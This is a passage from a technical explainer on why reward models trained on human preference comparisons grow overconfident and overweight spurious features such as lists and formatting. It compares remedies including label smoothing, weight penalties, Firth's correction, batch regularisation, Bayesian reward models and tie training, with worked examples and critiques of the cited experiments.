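| 0.3 | 0.40 | 2.07 | 0.53 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 3.32 | 1.29 | 0.405 |

Updating the labels prevents most of the growth after the first epoch, and A keeps nearly its full weight. But it can't undo the growth during the first epoch. In the last row, the model already predicts by the first update that B wins 75% of the time, so B's labels fall only to 0.82. That is still above the prediction, so the weight rises further.

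A developer whose reward model is overconfident after a single epoch should lower the learning rate or update the labels more often within the epoch. Lowering $\beta$ would make the overconfidence worse.

### The experiments

Zhu and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated version of their rare-comparison problem, with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 options. They compared three methods, with the learning rate set to 0.01 and $\beta$ to 0.001. Under ordinary maximum likelihood, the loss on new comparisons rose as training went on. With updated labels, the loss fell and then levelled off, and a policy that maximised the fitted scores reached the best option.

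The third method was pessimistic maximum likelihood, which subtracts a margin of error from each fitted score:

$$s_a^{\text{pessimistic}} = s_a - \frac{\lambda_a}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\lambda_a$ is larger for options with fewer comparisons, so a high score based on little evidence is reduced more. Earlier work by Zhu, Jiao and Jordan had shown that a policy based on these scores approaches the best policy if the scores are bounded and the best option appears in enough comparisons. In the simulation the scores were unbounded, and this method overfitted too. Subtracting a finite amount doesn't stop a score from growing without limit. Estimating a margin of error for a neural network also takes a lot of computation.

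Zhu and colleagues ran the simulation with a single random seed. They say they did this to keep the plot clean, because the trade-off between reward and drift depends heavily on which comparisons are sampled. That dependence is a reason to run the simulation with many seeds.

The second set of experiments used the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected, but replaced the human labels. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on that data, generated the replacements through the Bradley–Terry model. Zhu and colleagues then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on those labels, with $\beta = 0.7$. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs. With updated labels, the test loss kept falling steadily, and larger models gained more after the first epoch, possibly because they estimated the updated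 labels more accurately.

For each method, they also trained a language model with 125 million parameters against the reward model checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The true reward (the 6-billion-parameter model's score) began to fall within a few thousand steps when they used the ordinary reward model, but kept rising when they used the one trained with updated labels. In an appendix, they repeated the experiment on comparisons of Reddit summaries. The ordinary reward model's accuracy did not drop much there, and the two methods differed little in loss or accuracy, yet the language models' true rewards still differed considerably.

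These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence for the theory than they look. Theorem 3.3 requires $\beta T$ to be far below 1, and at $\beta = 0.7$ a single label update already brings it to 0.7. Zhu and colleagues also found it helpful to restore the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, because a bad set of labels could damage the model. This is a form of early stopping, which would help keep the loss from rising whatever labels the model trained on. The paper doesn't separate the effect of restoring checkpoints from that of the new labels.

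The reinforcement learning runs provide little evidence about the size of the margins. Their drift penalty was 0.001, so at the optimum even a correct list weight of 0.405 would multiply the odds of a list by $e^{405}$. With a penalty this weak, the outcome depends mainly on which responses score highest.

Because the artificial labels came from a 6-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues could have generated any number of them and so obtained good estimates of the population weights for length, lists and other features. They didn't measure feature weights, so the claim that their method reduces inflation in particular features rests on the theory and on calculations like the ones above.

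Zhu and colleagues also tried a second version of the algorithm, which keeps the hard labels and gives less weight to comparisons where the model's predictions are uncertain. With unlimited data, this version stays at the true margins once it reaches them. But in preliminary experiments it overfitted and did worse than the first version, which they take as a sign that results for unlimited data may be a poor guide when labels are scarce.

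### How a model confirms its own errors

When a model's own predictions are used to update its labels, a mistake can persist despite the evidence against it. In the earlier example, people didn't care about bold text. Ordinary training first gives bold text some weight, then removes that weight because of the 20 comparisons in which the bold response is worse.

Suppose each epoch lasts for $t = 0.1$. With hard labels, the weight on bold text falls from 0.27 after the first epoch to 0.02 after the fifth. With labels updated at $\beta = 0.7$, it never falls below 0.23, about a fifth of the weight on quality. The 20 comparisons that should have removed it have little effect, because one update lowers their average label for the better response from 80% to 72%, which is closer to what the model already predicts.

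The method keeps the weights on rare features small, because their labels soften before the model learns them. But it preserves a common feature that the model learns early for the wrong reason, which is a serious limitation for anyone worried about formatting.

Image classification researchers ran into the same problem in semi-supervised learning, where a network labels some of its own training images. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) calls it confirmation bias and recommends a minimum number of human-labelled examples in every batch. *CLS* (2022) warns that training a network to match a moving average of itself can make its mistakes irreversible, and instead has two networks label examples for each other.

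Reward models can't easily borrow the first remedy. Suppose the developer always keeps a share $c$ of the original hard label $y_0$ and fills the rest with the model's current prediction. The push on the margin is then

$$c\,y_0 + (1-c)\,\sigma(m) - \sigma(m) = c\,(y_0 - \sigma(m))$$

This is the ordinary push multiplied by $c$. The bold text would eventually lose its weight, but B's weight would still grow without limit, though more slowly. Anything that preserves the effect of the original evidence on the bold text's weight also preserves its effect on B's.

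### Related methods

Iterative data smoothing resembles self-distillation, in which a trained model's predictions become the labels for a new model of the same design. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed repeated rounds of self-distillation for functions fitted with a penalty on their complexity. Each round leaves the new model fewer basic patterns to build its predictions from, so a few rounds can reduce overfitting, but more rounds lead to underfitting. Iterative data smoothing instead keeps training the same model. In the calculation above, its predictions stop changing once the labels match them, because nothing shrinks the predictions further.

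Self-distillation can also correct some wrong labels. In the logistic regression setting of *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026), the new model averages over similar examples, so correctly labelled neighbours can offset a wrong label. When the share of wrong labels gets close to half, the average becomes unreliable, and a model trained only on the predictions no longer corrects the errors. Preference data are often in that range. When 60% of people like a feature, 40% of its labels contradict the majority preference.

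A closer forerunner of the algorithm comes from image classification. In *Self-Adaptive Training*, Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020) kept the labels fixed for 60 epochs. After each later epoch, they set each label to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the model's prediction. They also gave less weight to examples with uncertain labels. With 40% label noise on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 81.8% for early stopping and 71.6% for label smoothing. The method could do worse than ordinary training when the network was too small to fit the data.

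That success may not carry over to preferences. A method should replace the label "dog" on a photograph of a cat because it is wrong, but Feature A's 40 losses are correct labels that a reward model needs.

Nobody seems to have independently replicated iterative data smoothing on a language reward model. Several recent projects use related ideas, most of them with extra safeguards against a model reinforcing its own mistakes. *PerSPL* (2026), which trains Bradley–Terry models for individual users, lets the model label only comparisons that nobody has judged. It calibrates the scores on human-labelled comparisons alone and starts each round from a freshly initialised model, so mistakes from one round can carry over to the next only through the labels the model produced.

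*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) covers models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. Its method changes a label only when the model's prediction strongly contradicts it. This assumes that few labels are wrong, so a strong contradiction is more likely to come from a bad label than a bad prediction. That is reasonable for arithmetic, where a step is right or wrong, but much less so for human preferences, where a confident model may just be overconfident.

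Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that noisy labels alone are generally not enough to estimate how noisy each example is, so their method, *CleanRM*, adds a small set of carefully checked labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, also from 2026, doesn't rewrite labels but leaves out examples whose labels conflict with those of similar responses. Its automatic check flagged 39% of the samples in the helpfulness and harmlessness data as possibly mislabelled. Crowdworkers and researchers disagreed on about 37% of comparisons of this kind, so many of the flagged labels may record real disagreement. Both methods score single responses against a supposed true label of good or bad, and neither aims to reproduce how often people prefer one response to another.

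Developers who update labels should keep the held-out labels as people gave them, because the loss on held-out machine-made labels can stay stable while the loss on human choices rises substantially. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) reports this result for music reward models trained on machine-made labels. Using label smoothing and limiting this first stage of training to 1.5 epochs raised final accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8% on musicality, and from 71.0% to 74.0% on how well the music matched the request.

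Another option is to take soft labels from other models and skip the second epoch. *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, reports that its reward models memorised their data and that performance collapsed in a second epoch. The developers used an ensemble of reward models to relabel about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, trained on them for one epoch, and then trained on about 350,000 higher-quality ones. In that second stage, some labels were based on the strength of people's preferences, and tied pairs were labelled 0.5.

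## Penalising large scores and unwanted feature weights

A developer can also limit margins by adding a penalty to the training loss, so that a weight grows only while its growth reduces the loss on the labels by more than it increases the penalty. For a linear reward model, updating the labels between epochs has the same effect as penalising the square of each weight.

### A squared penalty on every weight

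The squared penalty adds $(\lambda/2)w^2$ to the summed loss for each feature weight $w$. It pulls the weight towards zero with strength $\lambda w$, and growth stops when this pull equals the push from the labels. For feature B, which won all three of its comparisons, the two balance when

$$\frac{3}{1 + e^{w}} = \lambda w$$

At $\lambda = 1$, B's weight is 0.88 and A's is 0.39, where A is the feature that won 60 of 100 comparisons. Label updating gave the same weights at $\beta = 0.001$. Both weights should be 0.405, so B's is finite but still 2.2 times too large.

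With a weight penalty, a feature that wins every comparison gets a larger weight the more comparisons it appears in, whereas label smoothing caps all such features at the same weight. At $\lambda = 1$, a feature that wins 30 out of 30 comparisons gets a weight of 2.43, and one that wins 300 out of 300 gets 4.24.

Choosing $\lambda$ means guessing how large feature weights usually are. The penalised fit is the most probable one if weights follow a normal distribution around zero with variance $1/\lambda$, so $\lambda = 1$ suits weights with a typical size of 1. If the typical size is 0.4, $\lambda$ should be 6.25, which gives B a weight of 0.21 and A a weight of 0.32. But a fabricated citation that lost all three of its comparisons would then get a weight of only −0.21, when its correct weight is −2.9. No single $\lambda$ suits every feature, but held-out log loss can be used to find the best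 compromise.

Training software usually averages the loss over comparisons instead of summing it. A $\lambda$ of 1 with the summed loss is equivalent to a $\lambda$ of about 0.01 with the averaged loss for these 103 comparisons, and 0.00001 for a dataset of 100,000.

In a neural network, the penalty depends on the size of a weight, not on its effect on the score. If the network doubles the values that represent lists, it can halve the weight on them without changing the score, and the penalty falls to a quarter. Penalising only the final layer therefore does little if training can enlarge that layer's inputs.

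### Firth's correction and a squared loss

The statistician David Firth proposed a different penalty in 1993 to remove most of the average error that maximum likelihood makes in small samples. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights, to the log-likelihood. For one weight and $k$ comparisons, the information is $k\,\sigma(w)(1-\sigma(w))$. This shrinks as the prediction approaches certainty, so the correction discourages extreme weights. The best fit satisfies

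$$\sigma(w) = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}}{k + 1}$$

In effect, Firth's correction adds half a win and half a loss to each feature's record. B's predicted win rate becomes 3.5 out of 4, which gives a weight of 1.95. A's weight stays at 0.40 because the correction adds only one vote in total to its hundred comparisons. Adding imaginary votes to every pair would shrink A's weight a lot.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' squared loss limits the margin itself. They designed it for training a language model directly on comparisons, but it can also train a reward model. The loss for a winner's margin $m$ is

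$$(m - c)^2$$

where $c$ is a fixed target. Once the margin passes $c$, the loss pulls it back. A feature that wins a share $p$ of otherwise equal comparisons gets a weight of $c(2p - 1)$, which is proportional to how far the win rate is from one half. With $c = 2$ this is close to the log-odds for mild preferences, so A gets 0.40. B gets 2.00, and would get the same after 300 wins out of 300. A developer who uses this loss has to convert margins to probabilities with $(1 + m/c)/2$, because the logistic function no longer applies. B's 2.00 then becomes a prediction of 100%, so the log loss is infinite as soon as B loses a new comparison.

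The table compares the methods. Its last two columns average over every record a feature like B could have, from three wins to none. For comparison, a model that gives B zero weight has an expected loss of 0.693.

| Method | A's weight | B's weight after 3 wins | B's average weight | Expected loss on a new comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.709 |
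| Squared penalty, $\lambda = 6.25$ | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.691 |
| Firth's correction | 0.40 | 1.95 | 0.37 | 0.795 |
| Squared loss, $c = 2$ | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | Infinite |

Firth's correction and the squared loss estimate B's weight nearly correctly on average, but the estimate varies so much from one record to another that the model would predict better without B. The squared penalty makes B's weight too small on average but still predicts better, because its errors on individual records are smaller. Firth's correction therefore suits an auditor estimating the weights that human labels support from a few hundred comparisons. It also takes a lot of computation for large models, because it needs the determinant of a matrix with a row for every weight. That is practical for a linear layer with a few thousand features but not for a whole network.

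### Penalising the average score of a batch

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked for the part of the network that makes margins grow. A typical reward model computes its score by multiplying the language model's last hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers, by a final layer of weights. They found that the length of the final layer's weight vector was near 1 both before and after training, but the distance between the winner's and the loser's hidden states grew steadily from epoch to epoch, as did the spread of that distance. A penalty on the final layer would not have addressed this growth.

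"On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment" attributes overfitting mainly to the growing spread in the size of the hidden states. It proposes batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which averages the scores of all the chosen and rejected responses in a batch, squares the average and adds $\lambda$ times the result to the Bradley–Terry loss.

To test it, Hong, Lee and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, in place of human judges. The prompts and responses came from UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. The training set had 51,200 comparisons, each between two responses to the same prompt. They trained reward models from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each and $\lambda = 0.001$.

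They tested the reward models on four kinds of held-out data, which combined familiar or new prompts with responses from familiar or new language models. The table gives results for the two models with 3 billion parameters. The first row shows accuracy, and the others show Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the reward model puts four responses in the same order as ArmoRM and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

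| Held-out data | Llama, ordinary loss | Llama, with penalty | Qwen, ordinary loss | Qwen, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts and language models | 84.8% | 84.9% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| New prompts | 0.679 | 0.702 | 0.705 | 0.720 |
| New language models | 0.620 | 0.640 | 0.592 | 0.599 |
| Both new | 0.609 | 0.631 | 0.587 | 0.611 |

The gains are consistent but small. In the bottom row, the penalty raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by about one percentage point for each model. The smaller models gained even less, and Llama with 1 billion parameters did not improve on familiar data.

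This design can't show whether the penalty reduces overconfidence about people's preferences. ArmoRM always gives the same response the same score, so it would repeat each of its choices every time, and predicting them with 100% confidence would be correct. Inflating all scores by the same factor also wouldn't change accuracy or Kendall's $\tau$, so these metrics can't detect it.

The most informative results for feature weights come from a larger experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on the Skywork preference data. Hong, Lee and colleagues evaluated the models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones. The wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the hard pairs and the less elaborate style in the easy pairs.

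| $\lambda$ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (public Skywork model) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of more than 5% on complex tasks, which refers to accuracy on the hard pairs. Overall accuracy did not change, but the gap between easy and hard pairs fell from 40.6 points to 26.2, so style had less influence on the scores. The change is still useful. Hong, Lee and colleagues cite the benchmark's finding that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a language model will do after training against the reward model, and that accuracy on easy pairs barely predicts it. The baseline was a public model that they had not trained, but the run with the weakest penalty nearly matched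 it, which suggests that other differences in training had little effect.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against the reward models and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare the model's answers with a baseline's and adjusts for length.

| Language model | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained against the ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
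| Trained against the penalised reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The penalised reward model led to answers about 40% shorter than either alternative. The reported 7% gain in win rate is relative. It amounts to 0.6 percentage points, or about five of the benchmark's 805 prompts, which could easily be chance. The drop in length is much too large to be chance, and it is consistent with the smaller influence of style on RM-Bench.

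### Why a zero average leaves margins free

The penalty's effect on style is hard to explain, because an average score of zero doesn't require small margins. If every winner scores 5 and every loser −5, the average and the penalty are both zero, yet the margin is 10 and the model gives the winner a 99.995% chance of being preferred. Raising a winner's score and lowering the loser's by the same amount reduces the Bradley–Terry loss without changing the average. If each response's score could be set independently, the optimal margins would therefore still be infinite with the penalty.

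Hong, Lee and colleagues argue that the penalty restrains extreme scores, citing a formula in which the pull on each response is proportional to its own score. That formula doesn't match the penalty as printed, which squares the average score of the batch. Its derivative gives every response the same pull, proportional to that average. The penalty therefore shifts the winner's and loser's scores equally and leaves the margin between them unchanged. In a batch that averages +1, it pushes a score of −5 even further from zero.

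The printed formula would be correct if the penalty were the average of the squared scores. That penalty does limit margins, but at $\lambda = 0.001$ the limit for a pair labelled once would be about 5.8, which gives a predicted probability of 99.7%.

The penalty must therefore work indirectly, through parameters that many responses share. If lists are common in both winning and losing responses, a large weight on lists raises the batch's average score, so the penalty restrains that weight. But training could also cancel this increase by lowering every score by a constant, which would leave the weight on lists unchanged. The reinforcement learning result can't come from such a constant shift, because the algorithm compares each response with another response to the same prompt.

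The measurements are consistent with the account of hidden states but do not prove it. With the penalty, the size of the hidden states varied less and stayed in a similar range across all four kinds of held-out data. A loss that pushes winners and losers further apart did worse than the ordinary loss on every test, as the account predicts. However, the worst results came from a loss that caps predictions at 80% by dividing each margin by the combined size of its two scores, so capping confidence was not enough to make a reward model generalise. A developer who adopts the batch penalty should still check the margins, because the formula does not keep them small.

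### A Bayesian reward model

In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang use a penalty that rules out infinite margins. Their reward model takes some example comparisons and a response as input, and outputs two numbers for the response, a utility and a confidence. For a pair of responses, the difference in utilities determines the predicted agreement rate $\mu$, just as a Bradley–Terry margin does. The confidences determine a concentration $\tau$, which is larger when there is less uncertainty about that rate. Together, $\mu$ and $\tau$ define a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability.

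The loss rewards high probabilities for the observed winner. It also adds $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the predicted distribution and a uniform one. Theorem 3.2 proves that the loss for a single comparison has exactly one minimum, and with the uniform prior it is at

$$\mu = \frac{1 + 1/\lambda}{2 + 1/\lambda}$$

The corresponding margin is $\ln(1 + 1/\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1$ it is 0.69, the margin that a uniform prior supports after one label. With a smaller $\lambda$, each label counts as $1/\lambda$ unanimous votes. At $\lambda = 0.1$ that is ten votes, and the margin can reach 2.40.

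In practice the limit is looser, because Hong, Tang and Wang divide $\lambda$ by the number of examples the model has processed. With their preferred $\lambda$ of 0.1 and 16 examples, each label counts as 160 votes, and the margin can reach 5.1, which gives a prediction of 99.4%. The examples come from other prompts, so they don't provide 160 judgments of this pair.

For a feature shared by many comparisons, the penalty has the same effect on the best predicted rate as label smoothing with $e = \lambda/(1 + 2\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it would reduce A's weight from 0.405 to 0.34 and give B a weight of 2.40, whether B had won all of 3 comparisons or all of 300.

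Most of the experiments test whether the examples can steer the model. Hong, Tang and Wang reversed the labels on a share of the examples, then measured the share of new pairs on which the model followed the reversed preference. They averaged the gap between the two shares. With 32 examples, the penalty with a fixed $\lambda$ reduced the gap from 0.25 to 0.14, and dividing $\lambda$ by the number of examples reduced it to 0.10. A Bradley–Terry model given the same examples had a gap of 0.26.

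They call this gap a calibration error, but calibration has a different meaning elsewhere in work on reward models. Suppose 30% of the examples are reversed and the model gives the reversed choice a 30% chance on every new pair. Those probabilities match the examples, but the gap would be 0.30 because the model would never score the reversed choice higher.

The Bayesian model's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, close to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model's 70.2%. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a small language model trained against the Bayesian model solved 53.8% of a 500-problem test, compared with 51.4% when trained against the Bradley–Terry model and 50.4% with an automatic check of the answers. Differences this small could be due to chance. The Bayesian model's reward in these runs was the utility multiplied by a function of the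 confidence, and the theorem does not bound that product.

### Ties as a penalty on one feature

All these penalties treat wanted and unwanted features alike. With a linear model, a developer could penalise only the weight on lists, but a neural network has no single parameter for lists. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, in which Moya and colleagues trace unwanted weight to mean bias and correlation leakage, proposes to do it through the training data. A tie is a pair of responses of equal quality that differ in an unwanted feature, with the winner chosen at random. If the model gives one of them a margin of $m$, the average loss is

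$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m) = \ln\left(2\cosh\frac{m}{2}\right) \approx \ln 2 + \frac{m^2}{8}$$

The loss on a tie is smallest when the margin is zero. Near zero it acts as a squared penalty on the feature's weight, and $T$ ties have about the same effect as a penalty with $\lambda = T/4$. For large margins the loss grows linearly, and its gradient with respect to the margin never exceeds one half in magnitude. One tie on feature B adds half a win and half a loss, exactly as Firth's correction does.

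The next table returns to the formal-style example, where the better response wins 70% of the time and people don't care about style. It shows the weight of formality with unlimited labels, before and after adding one tie for every ordinary comparison.

| Situation | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model can't measure quality | +0.24 | +0.12 |
| The reward model can measure quality, but the developer discarded comparisons until formal responses won exactly half | −0.24 | −0.11 |

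Ties shrink the unwanted weight whether it is positive or negative, and in the second row they lower the weight on quality only from 0.85 to 0.80. They don't remove the unwanted weight, though. Reducing it from +0.24 to 0.02 in the first row would take eleven ties for every comparison.

Picking a random winner for each tie is risky if training lasts several epochs, because a large network can memorise the picks. A soft label of one half gives the same average loss without a random winner to memorise.

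### Experiments with ties

Moya and colleagues trained linear models, small neural networks and language models with DPO, and report that ties reduced reliance on spurious features in all three. Results for the linear models matched the theory quantitatively. The language models' accuracy on comparisons of the original kind did not fall.

*Selective Tie Learning*, published in October 2026, examines which ties to use when training on all of them would take too much computation. A tie has no effect on training if the model already gives both responses equal scores. Moya, Matlia and colleagues therefore train once on the ordinary comparisons, then keep the ties with the largest score differences. They prove that this rule is the best on average, for small amounts of tie data, among rules that use only the score differences. The proof assumes a linear model and normally distributed feature differences.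 They also tested a rule that takes more computation and estimates how much each tie would change the model's reliance on spurious features.

They made each tie by taking a winning response and altering only its spurious features. They then measured accuracy on new comparisons in which the spurious features predicted the wrong response. One of the two language model tasks was a version of the earlier hotel choice, with seven irrelevant details. In the other, the safer response usually contained more emojis. Both tasks used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

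| Task | 500 ties chosen at random | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. In the linear experiment, 100 selected ties matched about 300 random ones. The selection rule that needs less compute did about as well as the other in most settings and better on emojis.

These gains are large, but the ties in these experiments are reliable by design, whereas a developer would have to find a way to make them reliable. A formula defines quality in the hotel experiment, so the ties have exactly equal quality, and removing emojis from a safe response leaves it safe. Moya, Matlia and colleagues say that their study does not address how to construct reliable ties or how many to use.

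Other ties can lower performance, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* when they added tied pairs to training data for translation and summarisation. The drop occurred with ordinary DPO but not with versions that replace the Bradley–Terry model with one that gives ties their own probability. Explicitly labelled ties like these needn't differ in any particular unwanted feature, so they may not provide the targeted penalty.

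### From DPO to separate reward models

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) extends its claims from DPO to RLHF. The mathematics supports this for a linear reward model, whose loss has the same form as DPO's in the paper's analysis. One experiment in *Selective Tie Learning* used a small neural reward model on synthetic features, and 500 selected ties beat 500 random ones by about 7.5 points. Neither project trained a separate reward model on text.

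For such a model, the tied responses would have to differ only in the unwanted feature. A developer might ask a language model to remove the lists from good answers, but some of the rewritten answers would be worse. A good reward model would correctly give a large margin to a pair made of a good answer and a worse rewrite, so selecting ties by margin would pick out these pairs. Training on them as ties would teach the model to ignore real faults. Someone should therefore check the selected ties, starting with the largest margins.

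A commenter on the tie-training post describes a developer who can't observe true quality and has to rely on careful review. Training on pairs that look equal after careful review would reduce the weight on features that mislead a hasty judge, but not on those that also mislead the careful reviewer.

The effect would also have to generalise from the ties to ordinary responses. A reward model scores each response separately, so it can't treat a pair of near copies as a special case. But a large network could learn to ignore lists only in texts that resemble the ties. Estimating the weight on lists from held-out ordinary comparisons would show whether this had happened.

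Adding ties shrinks correct weights as well as inflated ones. If people choose the response with a list 60% of the time, adding one tie for every comparison reduces the weight on lists from 0.405 to 0.20, and the model predicts 55%. That is appropriate if the developer has decided that lists shouldn't count. But if the aim is to predict what people choose, the tie labels are wrong, and the reward model becomes underconfident about lists.
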